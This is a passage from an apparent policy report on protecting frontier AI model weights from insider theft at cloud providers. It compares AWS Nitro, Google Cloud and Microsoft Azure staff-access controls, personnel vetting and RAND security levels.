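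If 1 in 100 cleared staff secretly worked for a foreign state, a two-person rule with randomly chosen pairs would put two of them together about once in 10,000 pairings. With one new pair on each of three daily shifts, that would happen roughly every nine years. The risk is much higher if the two can arrange to work together, which is why NIST's text suggests rotating these duties. It is also higher if one dishonest person can fool an honest partner.

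### Whether the rules cover the provider's staff

No control in the draft specifically mentions employees of a cloud company or data center landlord. But to enter in person, a provider's technician must either hold SenL-5 or have an escort, just like the developer's own engineers.

The draft is less clear about whether its requirements beyond physical entry cover a cloud provider's staff. It requires "the organization" to assign a tier to every position, based on access to the weights and critical infrastructure. The organization is presumably the AI developer, which may have no authority to classify or investigate another company's employees. The working copy is clearer. In the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, the vetting requirement applies to "personnel with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves," which would include a provider's technicians.

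Two supply chain controls also help. One assigns tiers to staff at outside companies that develop hardware, software or services for the system. These staff probably include provider engineers who write a host's hypervisor or firmware. The other requires a main contractor to put the same security terms into its subcontracts, so a cloud company could not avoid the rules by hiring a maintenance firm.

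Some provider staff could still affect a site without entering a Red Zone. For example, several zones might share power, cooling or fire suppression, and Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how much separation to require. The draft also has no specific control for remote repair through baseboard management controllers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, recommends that operators put the management network in the most sensitive category and harden every path to these controllers, which would help here.

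The draft also lets either the chief security officer or the site security manager certify the site. If a cloud company runs the building, the site security manager might be one of its employees, and the provider would in effect certify itself. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge more generally that they do not know whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

Under the draft, a provider would therefore have to do more than remove staff logins from its hosts. Removing them helps a developer meet several of RAND's measures, but the draft's air gap, one of about 40 controls, already rules out logins from outside. A host without logins would still fall well short if a technician could physically reach it alone. Root access would also be less useful to an insider, because the draft requires the accelerator to keep its memory closed even to someone with full control of the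 host. Current accelerators do not yet meet all of the draft's requirements for this.

### Can a private company vet well enough?

Staff at every tier complete a "Private SF-86," modeled on the US government's security clearance form. The employer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. It cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with foreign agents, which is a serious limitation when the expected attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

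Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is enough. Developers may also need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority. In the working copy, the SL5 Task Force now offers two paths, a government partnership or the private tiers, and says the partnership provides the strongest assurance. But in its *Open Questions*, from the same copy, the Task Force still asks whether private vetting can suffice.

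State law makes private vetting harder. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions an outside background investigation must disclose its scope, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of monitoring staff in California and Illinois as an open question.

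In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) argued that ordinary government clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that developers rely on many technical staff who are not US citizens. Citizenship may be less of a problem for data center technicians, who are probably easier to replace than leading researchers. A provider could perhaps assign a small, fully cleared team to one site, but a developer could hardly clear its whole research staff.

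A June 2026 US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to develop voluntary partnerships with companies within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, lists personnel vetting and data center security among the planned forms of help. The Just Security article suggests that the government could keep sensitive vetting findings to itself and send the employer only a recommendation about access. The article discusses only AI developers' employees, but the same arrangement could in principle cover a cloud company's technicians.

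Private vetting alone looks inadequate for SL5. Even the people who designed the private tiers do not claim that they can reliably find the agents of a leading intelligence service. The two-person rules reduce the damage a missed agent could do alone, but they do not make agents easier to find.

### Cost and feasibility

Some of the strongest doubts about the burden on AI companies come from the task force itself. Thiergart warned in the 2025 talk that the strict compartments of classified programs would reduce the companies' productivity too much, and that frontier engineers would not move to remote data centers. The draft seems to respond to both problems. It allows secure offices far from the data center and lets researchers run experiments fairly freely outside the enclaves. But these offices must all meet the Red Zone rules, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model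 across several distant sites may be infeasible.

The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 levels, proposes a national program to reach SL5 sooner, with personnel security as one of its main parts.

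RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a more optimistic view of the engineering. It presents a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that companies could build today with proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response. However, they only run trained models, so they avoid the problem of giving researchers enough access to develop new ones.

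According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from a research training program, the task force is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers to test its ideas in practice. It also plans to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap, which should help developers estimate the lost productivity before they commit to one.

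## AWS Nitro, a host with no staff login

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out machines through a service called EC2. Each rented machine is called an instance and is usually a virtual machine, but sometimes a whole server. In 2017 AWS launched the Nitro System, a server design that gives AWS staff no way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. AWS (2023) describes this as unique at the time. Every EC2 instance type that AWS has launched since early 2018 uses Nitro.

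### How the host works

A conventional host often runs a full operating system beside the hypervisor to handle storage, networking and management, and administrators log in to it. AWS moved those jobs onto Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own processors and firmware. The cards sit in the same case as the server's main board and share its power supply, but customers' workloads run only on the main board. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, every component that communicates with the outside world runs on the cards.

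The storage and network cards also encrypt data and keep the keys in their own memory, where neither AWS staff nor customers' software can read them. The cards do not encrypt a model's weights while the accelerators are using them.

One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the whole server. When it starts, it checks each stage of its firmware before running the next. If it finds a change, it cannot unlock the keys it needs to continue, and the server drops out of service before any customer can use it.

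The Nitro Security Chip extends these checks to the main board. It holds the processors and the baseboard management controller in reset until the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware. It then blocks unauthorized firmware changes, even by a bare-metal customer with full control of the processors. It also acts as a firewall between the processors and the baseboard management controller, which on an ordinary server gives staff powerful access to the machine.

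The Nitro Controller then loads a signed copy of the Nitro Hypervisor, which assigns accelerators to virtual machines. The hypervisor has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no command line. Liguori, an AWS vice president, states in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the host has no equivalent of a root user.

Staff maintain a host by sending commands to the Nitro Controller. AWS says that it offers only a limited set of commands, that it authenticates, authorizes and logs each one, and that none gives an operator access to customer data. AWS's *Passive communications design* states that in production, neither the Nitro Controller nor the hypervisor ever starts an outgoing connection. Even the logs stay on the server until AWS's management system requests them. An outgoing connection would therefore indicate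 a bug or a break-in, and AWS designed the service to raise an alarm if one occurs.

### A repair from fault to fix

Suppose an accelerator starts producing errors while it serves a model. AWS's documents imply roughly the following sequence.

The management system regularly collects measurements from the Nitro Controller, so the fault can show up without anyone connecting to the host. To act on it, an operator needs a digital token, which covers only specific resources and expires quickly. With the right token, the operator can have the system stop, start or reset the machine. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period.

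The operator cannot open a command line, run their own scripts or install a special patch on that one host. They also cannot move the customer's data to another machine, and there is no emergency procedure for switching off the protections.

If a reset does not help, AWS's terms allow it to replace the instance, and the developer then loads the weights onto another host. A technician swaps the accelerator in the faulty server. The technician has no login but can reach the board, drives and cables. The removed accelerator loses the weights soon after the power goes off because its memory needs power to hold data. When the server restarts, the Nitro Controller verifies the firmware before it lets the processors run.

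Some faults are too subtle for this process. AWS engineers cannot debug them on the production host, so when a customer asks, they work together to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. AWS admits that this is less convenient. The debugging hardware presumably allows access that production hosts do not, so a developer would be wise to reproduce the fault with dummy weights.

### What NCC Group reviewed

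In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine its claims about staff access. NCC Group published the result on May 3, 2023, as *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), which describes the work as an architecture review of the Nitro design. AWS asked the consultants to look at the maintenance commands, how they are developed and deployed, and the people involved, including operators, Nitro developers and the staff who assign access rights.

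The consultants affirmed seven claims about production hosts:

- No AWS employee can log in to the host.
- No maintenance command can access customer content on the host.
- No employee can access customer content on the host's own storage or on encrypted network volumes.
- No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network.
- Every maintenance command requires authentication and authorization.
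- AWS logs all access to these commands.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan (2023) conclude in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, that the architecture fully supports each claim. They found no other way for operators to interact with hosts. In their view, an operator who abused the commands could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure, interrupting some customers' work but not reading their data.

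NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design but did not test a Nitro server. Its consultants interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. They also watched shared screens and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did not examine how AWS had implemented particular components, and they say they cannot attest that the implementation matches the design.

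NCC Group did not assess the hypervisor, the cards, the cards' firmware and software, or EC2's control services in general. It left out physical security, and it either excluded or deferred to another study the question of how the cards and the startup checks would hold up against a physical attacker. Redford and Kuan give no assurance about later changes to the technology or to AWS's policy, whether voluntary or forced.

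The review is still useful evidence, because several weeks of discussions with AWS engineers gave the consultants a good opportunity to find any emergency login or command for copying memory that AWS had kept. But they relied on what AWS showed them, and their report is more than three years old.

### What AWS promises in its contract

AWS made the design claim a contractual one in May 2023. In the current service terms, AWS (2026) states that its personnel have no access to customer content on Nitro instances and no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify it. The clause applies to all customers and lists no exceptions. AWS's general ban on remote staff access to customer data does have exceptions.

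The clause covers instances and encrypted network volumes, but not unencrypted volumes, which customers can still choose to use, or checkpoints in a separate storage service. Under the other terms, AWS provides previews of new services for evaluation and advises against using them for sensitive data unless it tells the customer otherwise. A frontier model developer testing a new type of instance early should therefore not assume that it can safely load real weights. EC2 customers also waive any right of physical access to the servers, so they cannot inspect the hardware themselves.

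A contract gives AWS a strong reason not to reintroduce staff access, since doing so would breach its agreements with every customer at once. It offers much less protection against an employee who is already willing to commit a crime, and compensation would not get a stolen model back.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the host, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This small program sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The larger hypervisor still decides which machines to create and when they run, but it must use the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that AWS separated this part because the full hypervisor was too complex to verify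 easily.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified in every case, not only the cases someone has tested. AWS's researchers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the Rust programming language and checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and the total has since grown to about 330,000.

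Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four kinds of proved property:

- **Confidentiality and integrity:** no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- **Functional correctness:** each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- **No runtime errors:** the verified code never crashes because of an invalid operation.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.

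The researchers define confidentiality by comparing two copies of a server that differ only in the weights inside one virtual machine. If an observer cannot tell the copies apart before an operation, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart afterwards. Otherwise the operation has leaked something about the weights. The definition makes exceptions for information the system is supposed to release.

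The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, so they would not detect a flaw in the processor. They also do not yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the verified parts as the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions and part of the error handling. They have yet to verify the management of PCI devices, which normally include accelerators.

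The engine runs on instances with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor, starting with the M9g and M9gd types. AWS has not announced it for the instances that developers rent for large models, which use NVIDIA chips or Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI accelerators. The proofs therefore provide little evidence about the hosts that hold frontier weights today, although they show what AWS could eventually offer there.

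### Do accelerator instances have the same protection?

The ban on staff access appears to extend to accelerators. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* list the Nitro versions of the NVIDIA-based P5 and P6 families and the Trainium2-based Trn2 family. AWS says that nobody at the company can access instances that run these kinds of chips or the data that customers send to an accelerator. Wilson (2026) repeats the claim for AI accelerators in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* and includes model weights among the things operators must not see.

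The architecture makes these statements plausible, because the hypervisor assigns an accelerator to the customer's virtual machine, and adding one does not create a login on the host. But none of the seven claims that NCC Group affirmed mentions accelerators. The evidence for these statements is AWS's own word, its contract and the general design.

Physical protection is weaker for accelerator memory than for host memory. AWS encrypts the host memory of instances with recent processors, starting with Graviton2, AMD Milan and Intel Ice Lake, so someone who removes a memory module gets encrypted data. AWS makes no such general promise for accelerator memory, where the weights spend most of their time. AWSInsider (2024) reported plans to extend encryption to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and Trainium2, but this is an addition to the basic Nitro design.

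Traffic between hosts also needs protection, because reinforcement learning repeatedly sends new weights across the network. AWS (2025) says its hardware automatically encrypts traffic between modern Nitro instances, and since November 2025 customers have been able to enforce this. Elsewhere, AWS says automatic encryption covers only "some instance types" and only under certain conditions. AWS lists encryption in transit under version 3 of the Nitro hardware and mentions GPU and Trainium instances under version 4, so the largest AI instances probably have it. A developer should still check the exact instance type at both ends of a connection.

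The Nitro network cards cannot encrypt traffic that bypasses them. Accelerators in the same server exchange data over direct links that don't pass through the cards, and in some NVIDIA systems these links connect a whole rack. Amazon lists protected communication between accelerators as one of three principles for its AI infrastructure, but it credits the original Nitro System only with keeping the operator away from customers' data.

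### Who could still reach the weights

#### People who write and deploy the software

AWS engineers write the hypervisor and the Nitro cards' firmware, and AWS signs both. AWS can replace a running hypervisor almost imperceptibly. This helps it fix security flaws quickly, but it would also hide a malicious update from customers. The altered hypervisor would have no network connection, but it could in principle copy weights into another virtual machine that has one on the same host.

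AWS responds that no employee can deploy code directly. Redford and Kuan describe several layers of review and authorization, and conclude that even someone with a Nitro developer's access could not insert unauthorized functions. They base this on interviews and documents, and partly on the incentives of the people involved. But a foreign intelligence service could give an employee a reason to want customers' data, even if ordinary employees have none. An engineer could also write a subtle flaw that looks like an honest mistake and passes review.

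Customers cannot easily check this for themselves. AWS offers attestation, but it mainly proves which software runs inside the customer's own instance, and the Nitro System supplies the evidence. If somebody had altered the host software, that evidence might be unreliable. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. This would help, but inspectors would also need to know that the hosts run that code.

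#### People who handle the hardware

AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, video surveillance, biometric checks and intrusion detection at data centers. Authorized staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the servers, and they escort all visitors. AWS logs staff entries, revokes access when someone's job no longer requires it, and keeps control of drives that held customer data until it has securely decommissioned them.

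These measures protect well against strangers and the theft of old drives. They are less effective against a technician with a valid reason to be there, since AWS describes no rule requiring authorized staff to work in pairs. Wilson says the Nitro Security Chip protects against physical attacks, but NCC Group did not examine that protection. Someone at the rack might be able to tap the link between a processor and an accelerator, and researchers have broken hardware designed to resist such attacks.

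#### Governments with a legal order

AWS's *Data Privacy FAQ* states that the company discloses customer information only when a valid and binding order requires it. In its terms, AWS (2020) also promised to notify customers of such orders unless the law forbids it. Nitro adds a technical safeguard, because AWS cannot hand over a running instance's memory if none of its staff can read it. A developer can also encrypt stored weights with keys it keeps outside AWS, so that AWS would have only encrypted files to disclose.

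But AWS could build new access if a government compelled it to, since it controls the software and the signing keys. Redford and Kuan exclude this kind of forced change from their assurance. Building that access would probably involve more people than a secret login would, which makes it harder to hide, and AWS might challenge the order in court, but neither obstacle is part of the Nitro design.

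#### The customer's own administrators

Nitro keeps AWS's staff out of an instance, but the developer's administrators can still log in. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends building an instance image with no interactive access, read-only storage and only trusted software. The developer can then use attestation to release the decryption key for the weights only to an instance running that exact image. If an administrator adds a login, the image changes and the instance no longer gets the key. AWS introduced this kind of attestation for ordinary instances in 2025. It can protect models on GPUs and other accelerators, according to an account of an AWS talk, *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*.

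Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS offers other companies' models, runs them in an account that AWS owns, so the customer in this case is AWS itself. Removing logins from the host is not enough here, because AWS staff could have administrative rights inside the instance. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes how AWS tried to solve this in Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock. AWS says it left out every technical means for operators to access customer data and that automated systems do the administration. A developer that supplies a model to Bedrock should therefore ask about the service's design as well as the host's, and whether the promises about customer data also cover the developer's weights.

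### How Nitro does on the seven tests

The results below are an interpretation of AWS's published design, not a score from RAND. They assume a standard AWS region with accelerator instances.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login and memory | Pass | Staff have no login and no command that reads memory |
| 2. Host software | Probable pass | Changes need review, signing and a deployment service, but NCC Group did not test this in practice |
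| 3. Dedicated equipment | Fail | A developer can rent whole servers, but shares the cloud network |
| 4. Physical access | Not shown | AWS describes strict entry controls but no two-person rule |
| 5. Encryption in use | Fail | The basic design does not encrypt weights in accelerator memory |
| 6. Output limits | Fail | The network cards are fast, and no hardware caps the total |
| 7. Vetting | Not shown | AWS limits entry to people with a business need, which does not establish how closely it screens them |

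The failure on dedicated equipment is the most debatable, because Nitro isolates customers from one another and encrypts much of their traffic, and RAND allows developers to reach the same goal by other means. But in 2024, seven years after AWS launched Nitro, RAND specifically recommended a network like AWS GovCloud over standard AWS, so it evidently did not consider the standard cloud's protections sufficient at SL3. A developer could fix this by moving to GovCloud, if eligible, or by negotiating a similarly separate network.

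AWS and RAND mean different things by confidential computing. AWS applies the term to every Nitro instance, on the grounds that its staff cannot access them. RAND's SL4 measure on encryption in use sets stricter conditions, such as resistance to physical attack, which the basic Nitro design does not meet even if all of AWS's claims about staff access are true.

Limiting output is a problem at almost any cloud because customers pay for fast networks. AWS lists speeds of up to 100 gigabits per second for each network card on its GPU and Trainium instances with Nitro version 4. At that speed, 1 terabyte of weights could leave through a single card in 80 seconds. Nitro stops provider staff from starting such a transfer, but an intruder in the developer's account could still do so.

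Under the functional reading of RAND's third-party rule, Nitro removes the main obstacle that provider staff pose to SL3. A developer on a dedicated network could plausibly meet SL3's provider-related requirements if AWS also showed that it screens the relevant staff closely enough. SL4 would require substantial changes to the building, the accelerators and the network. Under the strict reading, Nitro does not even reach SL3, because AWS can still change the software that keeps its staff out.

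## Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and their limits on staff access

Google and Microsoft, like AWS, give their staff no access to customers' data by default. But AWS built a host with no login at all, while Google and Microsoft let engineers access machines under certain conditions. An engineer requests access, gives a reason, usually waits for approval, and loses the access after a set time.

An insider who wants to steal weights from a host with no login must first create a way in, for example by getting altered software past its reviewers. If the host grants access on approval, the insider only has to make the theft look like a repair, since engineers already use that access for real repairs. Protection then depends on who approves a request, how much the approver can see, and when staff may skip the approval.

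### How Google's engineers reach a machine

Google's engineers used to administer machines through SSH, a standard tool for opening a command line on a remote computer. In a paper last updated in June 2024, Google explains that anyone with this access can change a running program or steal its credentials, and that such sessions are hard to audit. Google began logging the commands and scanning them for malicious behavior, but it acknowledges that intruders can evade this kind of detection.

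Google now wants automation to make most changes to its production systems. When engineers have to step in, they mostly use safe proxies, tools that run a predefined set of commands on their behalf. An engineer can check how much of a machine's capacity is in use without approval, but needs a colleague's approval to delete files. Teams that can't predict which commands they will need send them through a proxy that a security team runs, and a second authorized person has to approve anything unusual.

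An engineer who needs broader powers over a service can request temporary membership in the role that runs it. A colleague must approve the request, and the membership typically lasts less than a day. Members can read the role's data and run code with its authority.

Some faults are too complex to debug through a proxy, so a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still get a command line if another authorized person approves. In a lockout, when the normal ways in have failed, one engineer may log in without anyone's approval. Google stores the SSH keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. Google does not say how many people are needed to retrieve a key.

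The strictest controls do not yet cover every service. Google's examples of services that use them include Filestore and Cloud SQL, which store customers' files and databases. The examples do not include Compute Engine or Cloud TPU, through which a developer would rent virtual machines and Google's own AI chips. Those two services may well use the controls, but a developer should ask Google.

Google also controls which software can run. Borg, its cluster manager, assigns programs to machines, and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the checks a program must pass first. At least one engineer other than the author reviews the code. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a record of what went into it. Borg checks that the program meets the policy for that service before starting it. An engineer who wanted to run code that copies customers' data would normally have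 to get it past a reviewer.

In an emergency, however, a developer can override the check and run unreviewed code after writing a justification. Google saves a snapshot of the code and notifies its central security team and the service's owners, but does not mention anyone approving the deployment beforehand. A notification could come too late, since copying the weights may take only minutes. Google says nobody can act alone on its most critical services, such as those that manage identities, even in an emergency, except in a lockout.

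Google also uses unspecified "alternative controls" instead of human review for some fast-changing machine learning code. This probably matters most for Google's own models, whose developers work for the same company as the cloud staff.

### What Google's customers can see and refuse

Google's documents are inconsistent about whether an employee always needs a second person's approval to access customer data. A February 2025 document states the principle that staff cannot access customer data unless another individual approves. But its list of conditions includes a colleague's approval only if the access tools require it. Elsewhere, Google says it is "extremely difficult" for one employee to access customer data alone. A cautious developer would rely only on the weakest of these statements.

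Google Cloud customers can use Access Transparency to see logs of what Google's staff do with customer data, and Access Approval to refuse staff requests for access. Google's *Supported services* lists Compute Engine, Cloud TPU and Cloud Storage among the services that support Access Approval, so the feature covers the main places where a developer would keep weights.

Access Approval has gaps. According to Google's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google may automatically approve a request to deal with an urgent outage, and the customer then sees "auto approved" in the log. Google also says that any employee who matches an approval's scope, for example by having the same justification and location, can use it during the approved period.

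Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the kinds of access that the logs leave out, including access that Google is legally barred from disclosing and access by its standard automated systems, whose code several people have reviewed. The same exclusions apply to Access Approval. Malicious code that got through the code review might therefore read a customer's data without creating a log entry or a request for approval.

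Google also guards against technicians who misuse their access to the data center floor. It removes or disables exposed ports, locks down management controllers and sometimes encloses racks. If a rack door alarm goes off and someone opens a machine's case, the system can wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network. This is a more active defense than the entry controls that AWS describes. But Google does not explain how the system handles a technician with a genuine repair order, who also has to open the door and the case.

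### How Microsoft's engineers reach a machine

Microsoft's engineers have what the company calls zero standing access. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, an engineer who joins a service team must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval to receive an account, which carries no administrative privileges. To do work that needs those privileges, the engineer submits a request through a tool called Lockbox, which rejects requests outside the engineer's role. If a reviewer approves the request, the engineer gets only the privileges needed for the task, and they expire automatically.

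Data center technicians have no logins to these systems, so engineers administer them remotely. The engineers use Secure Admin Workstations, which have locked USB ports and very little software, and connect through monitored gateways. Microsoft requires everyone who operates Azure's infrastructure to use these workstations.

The workstations help stop outsiders from taking over an engineer's login, and they make it hard to carry weights away on a USB stick. They offer less protection if the engineer is the thief, since someone with enough control of a server could send the weights directly from it to another.

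It is less clear what an engineer can do after getting in. Microsoft says that engineers access Microsoft 365, the company's office software service, through Remote Desktop and Remote PowerShell, which both give them an interactive session. Azure hosts may work differently. Microsoft describes the approval process for access to Azure in detail, but does not say whether an engineer on a host could read a customer's memory.

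Newer Azure hosts have some of the same features as AWS's Nitro. Microsoft has moved management software from the main processor to a separate controller, Azure Boost, which keeps that software apart from customers' workloads. Microsoft says the controller's operating system also limits each program to the privileges it needs. But separate hardware does not by itself prevent staff from logging in, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has removed logins from these hosts, as AWS did.

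*Securing our future* (2026), one of Microsoft's regular reports on its wider security program, states that phishing-resistant login checks now protect 99.97 percent of the company's user and device pairs. This should make engineers' accounts harder to steal. To judge insider risk, a developer would also need to know how often staff get access to hosts, which the report does not state.

### An emergency repair on Azure

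Suppose a storage fault at night takes down virtual machines that serve a model. Based on Microsoft's description of how its support engineers get access, the response would probably go roughly as follows.

The engineer first tries standard tools and the data that the service generates about itself. If those are not enough, the engineer requests temporary access. An automated system checks which resources the request covers, how the engineer logged in and the permissions involved. Under some rules, a manager must also approve the request.

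If an ordinary repair requires direct access to the developer's data and the developer has turned on Customer Lockbox, the developer can approve or reject the access request. Someone at the developer gets an email and can look up the support ticket before deciding. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires.

Microsoft exempts emergencies from Customer Lockbox, including outages, security incidents and investigations of abuse, so the engineer can go ahead without the developer's approval, which could take up to four days. Microsoft says that these events are rare and that most don't require customer data. Customer Lockbox also doesn't cover legal demands for data or accidental exposure, which can happen when engineers capture network traffic during troubleshooting. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, likewise warns customers that emergencies and legal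 demands can bypass Customer Lockbox.

Once inside, the engineer fixes the fault, and the access expires. Before it does, a dishonest engineer with enough privileges could copy the weights. An outage is a good time to do this, because people approve requests quickly and expect unusual activity. An engineer who can cause an outage can choose when it happens. An outsider who had taken over the engineer's workstation could do much the same.

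The number of people who have to cooperate depends on the route.

| Route | Approval beforehand | People needed for a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Google: risky command, temporary role or command line | A second authorized employee | Two, or one who deceives the other |
| Google: login during a lockout | None | One, with an offline key |
| Google: emergency deployment of code | None described for ordinary services | Possibly one |
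| Azure: request that needs a manager | An internal approver | Two, or one who deceives the other |
| Azure: request that needs no manager | An automated check, and sometimes the customer | One, who may have to deceive the customer |

One dishonest employee can get around a rule that requires a second person's approval if the approver believes a false explanation for the request. The rule works best when the approver understands the request well enough to notice something wrong.

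### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the US investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. These systems held the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Microsoft worked around this rule by hiring "digital escorts," US citizens with security clearances who entered commands for the foreign engineers.

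An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. On a video call, the engineer would briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix. The engineer would then send the commands, and the escort would paste them into the government's system.

Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China.

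Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. But he also said that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. US government guidance on maintenance work had asked for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared.

Microsoft responded that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that Lockbox let a US employee review requests. It also cited monitoring and automated code reviews. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the concept, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Insight Global said it tested candidates' technical skills in interviews. ProPublica found no confirmed case of an escorted engineer attacking the government,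 but said it would be difficult to know whether one had.

Microsoft also said that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given to the Defense Department. According to ProPublica, the plan did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth quickly responded that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems, ProPublica reported, and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for that work. In August, according to ProPublica, the department sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. ProPublica reported that in September the department banned cloud vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by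 other foreign engineers. Microsoft had also used escorts in a separate government cloud, and ProPublica identified the Justice Department's Antitrust Division as one of its users.

The new rules protect the Pentagon's systems but not an AI developer's commercial cluster, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft uses escorts on machines that hold frontier weights. The case still matters for weights because it shows how approval can fail when everyone follows the procedure. The engineers decided what the commands did, which is most of what a thief would need, yet Microsoft could say they had no direct access because an escort typed the commands.

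Erickson said an escort provides "a recording and a witness." That may deter some people, and it helps investigators afterwards, but by then it is too late to prevent the theft of model weights. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected a malicious update to be caught eventually, but did not know whether that would happen before it did damage.

Google's approvers are probably better able than the escorts to spot a harmful command, since they are authorized colleagues who often review individual commands. They could still miss a harmful line in a long script during an outage. A customer's approver is less able to judge a request. On Azure, the approver sees the request and the support ticket, but probably knows little about how Microsoft repairs its hosts. The approver can refuse a request that has no obvious purpose, but can't easily tell whether the engineer will do only what the ticket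 describes.

### How Google and Microsoft do on the seven tests

As with AWS, the results below are an interpretation of what Google and Microsoft have published, not scores from RAND. They apply to ordinary accelerator machines in a standard region.

| Test | Google | Microsoft | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login and memory | Fail | Fail | Some staff can get access on approval, and neither company rules out reading memory |
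| 2. Host software | Probable pass | Not shown | Google requires a second reviewer but allows emergency overrides; Microsoft requires a minimum number of approvers but does not give the number |
| 3. Dedicated equipment | Fail | Fail | Customers share the cloud network, even if they rent whole machines |
| 4. Physical access | Not shown | Not shown | Neither company describes a rule against technicians working alone |
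| 5. Encryption in use | Fail | Fail | Ordinary machines hold readable weights while the model runs |
| 6. Output limits | Fail | Fail | Neither company describes a hardware cap on the data that can leave |
| 7. Vetting | Not shown | Probable fail | Microsoft repeats screening every two years; RAND suggests every six months for people with access to weights |

Google and Microsoft differ from AWS mainly on the first test, which AWS passes. Google comes closer to passing than Microsoft because it has removed command-line access for most of its staff and describes in more detail what the rest may do. Under the functional reading of RAND's third-party rule, either company could still argue that its staff have no practical access to the weights, but it would have to show that engineers cannot read customer memory during an approved session, including in an emergency. Under the strict reading,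 both companies fail, as does AWS.

RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people who may copy the weights is another problem. The limit should arguably include everyone who could get root access to the host, not just the engineers who have it on a given day. Google says only "a few teams" keep command-line access, but those teams could easily include more than 20 people. Microsoft does not say how many engineers can request access to a given host.

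Microsoft reports that its code repositories enforce a minimum number of approvers, and that nearly all changes to production code include a check that a real person is present. Microsoft would probably pass on host software if it also published confirmation that the minimum is at least one person besides the author and that the same rule covers firmware.

Customer Lockbox also covers a service that Microsoft lists as "OpenAI," presumably the one through which Azure customers use OpenAI's models. The customer in that case is the business that sends requests to the model, so Microsoft would use Customer Lockbox to ask that business for approval before an engineer looked at its data. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that OpenAI could approve or refuse access to the weights.

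### Clusters built for one AI developer

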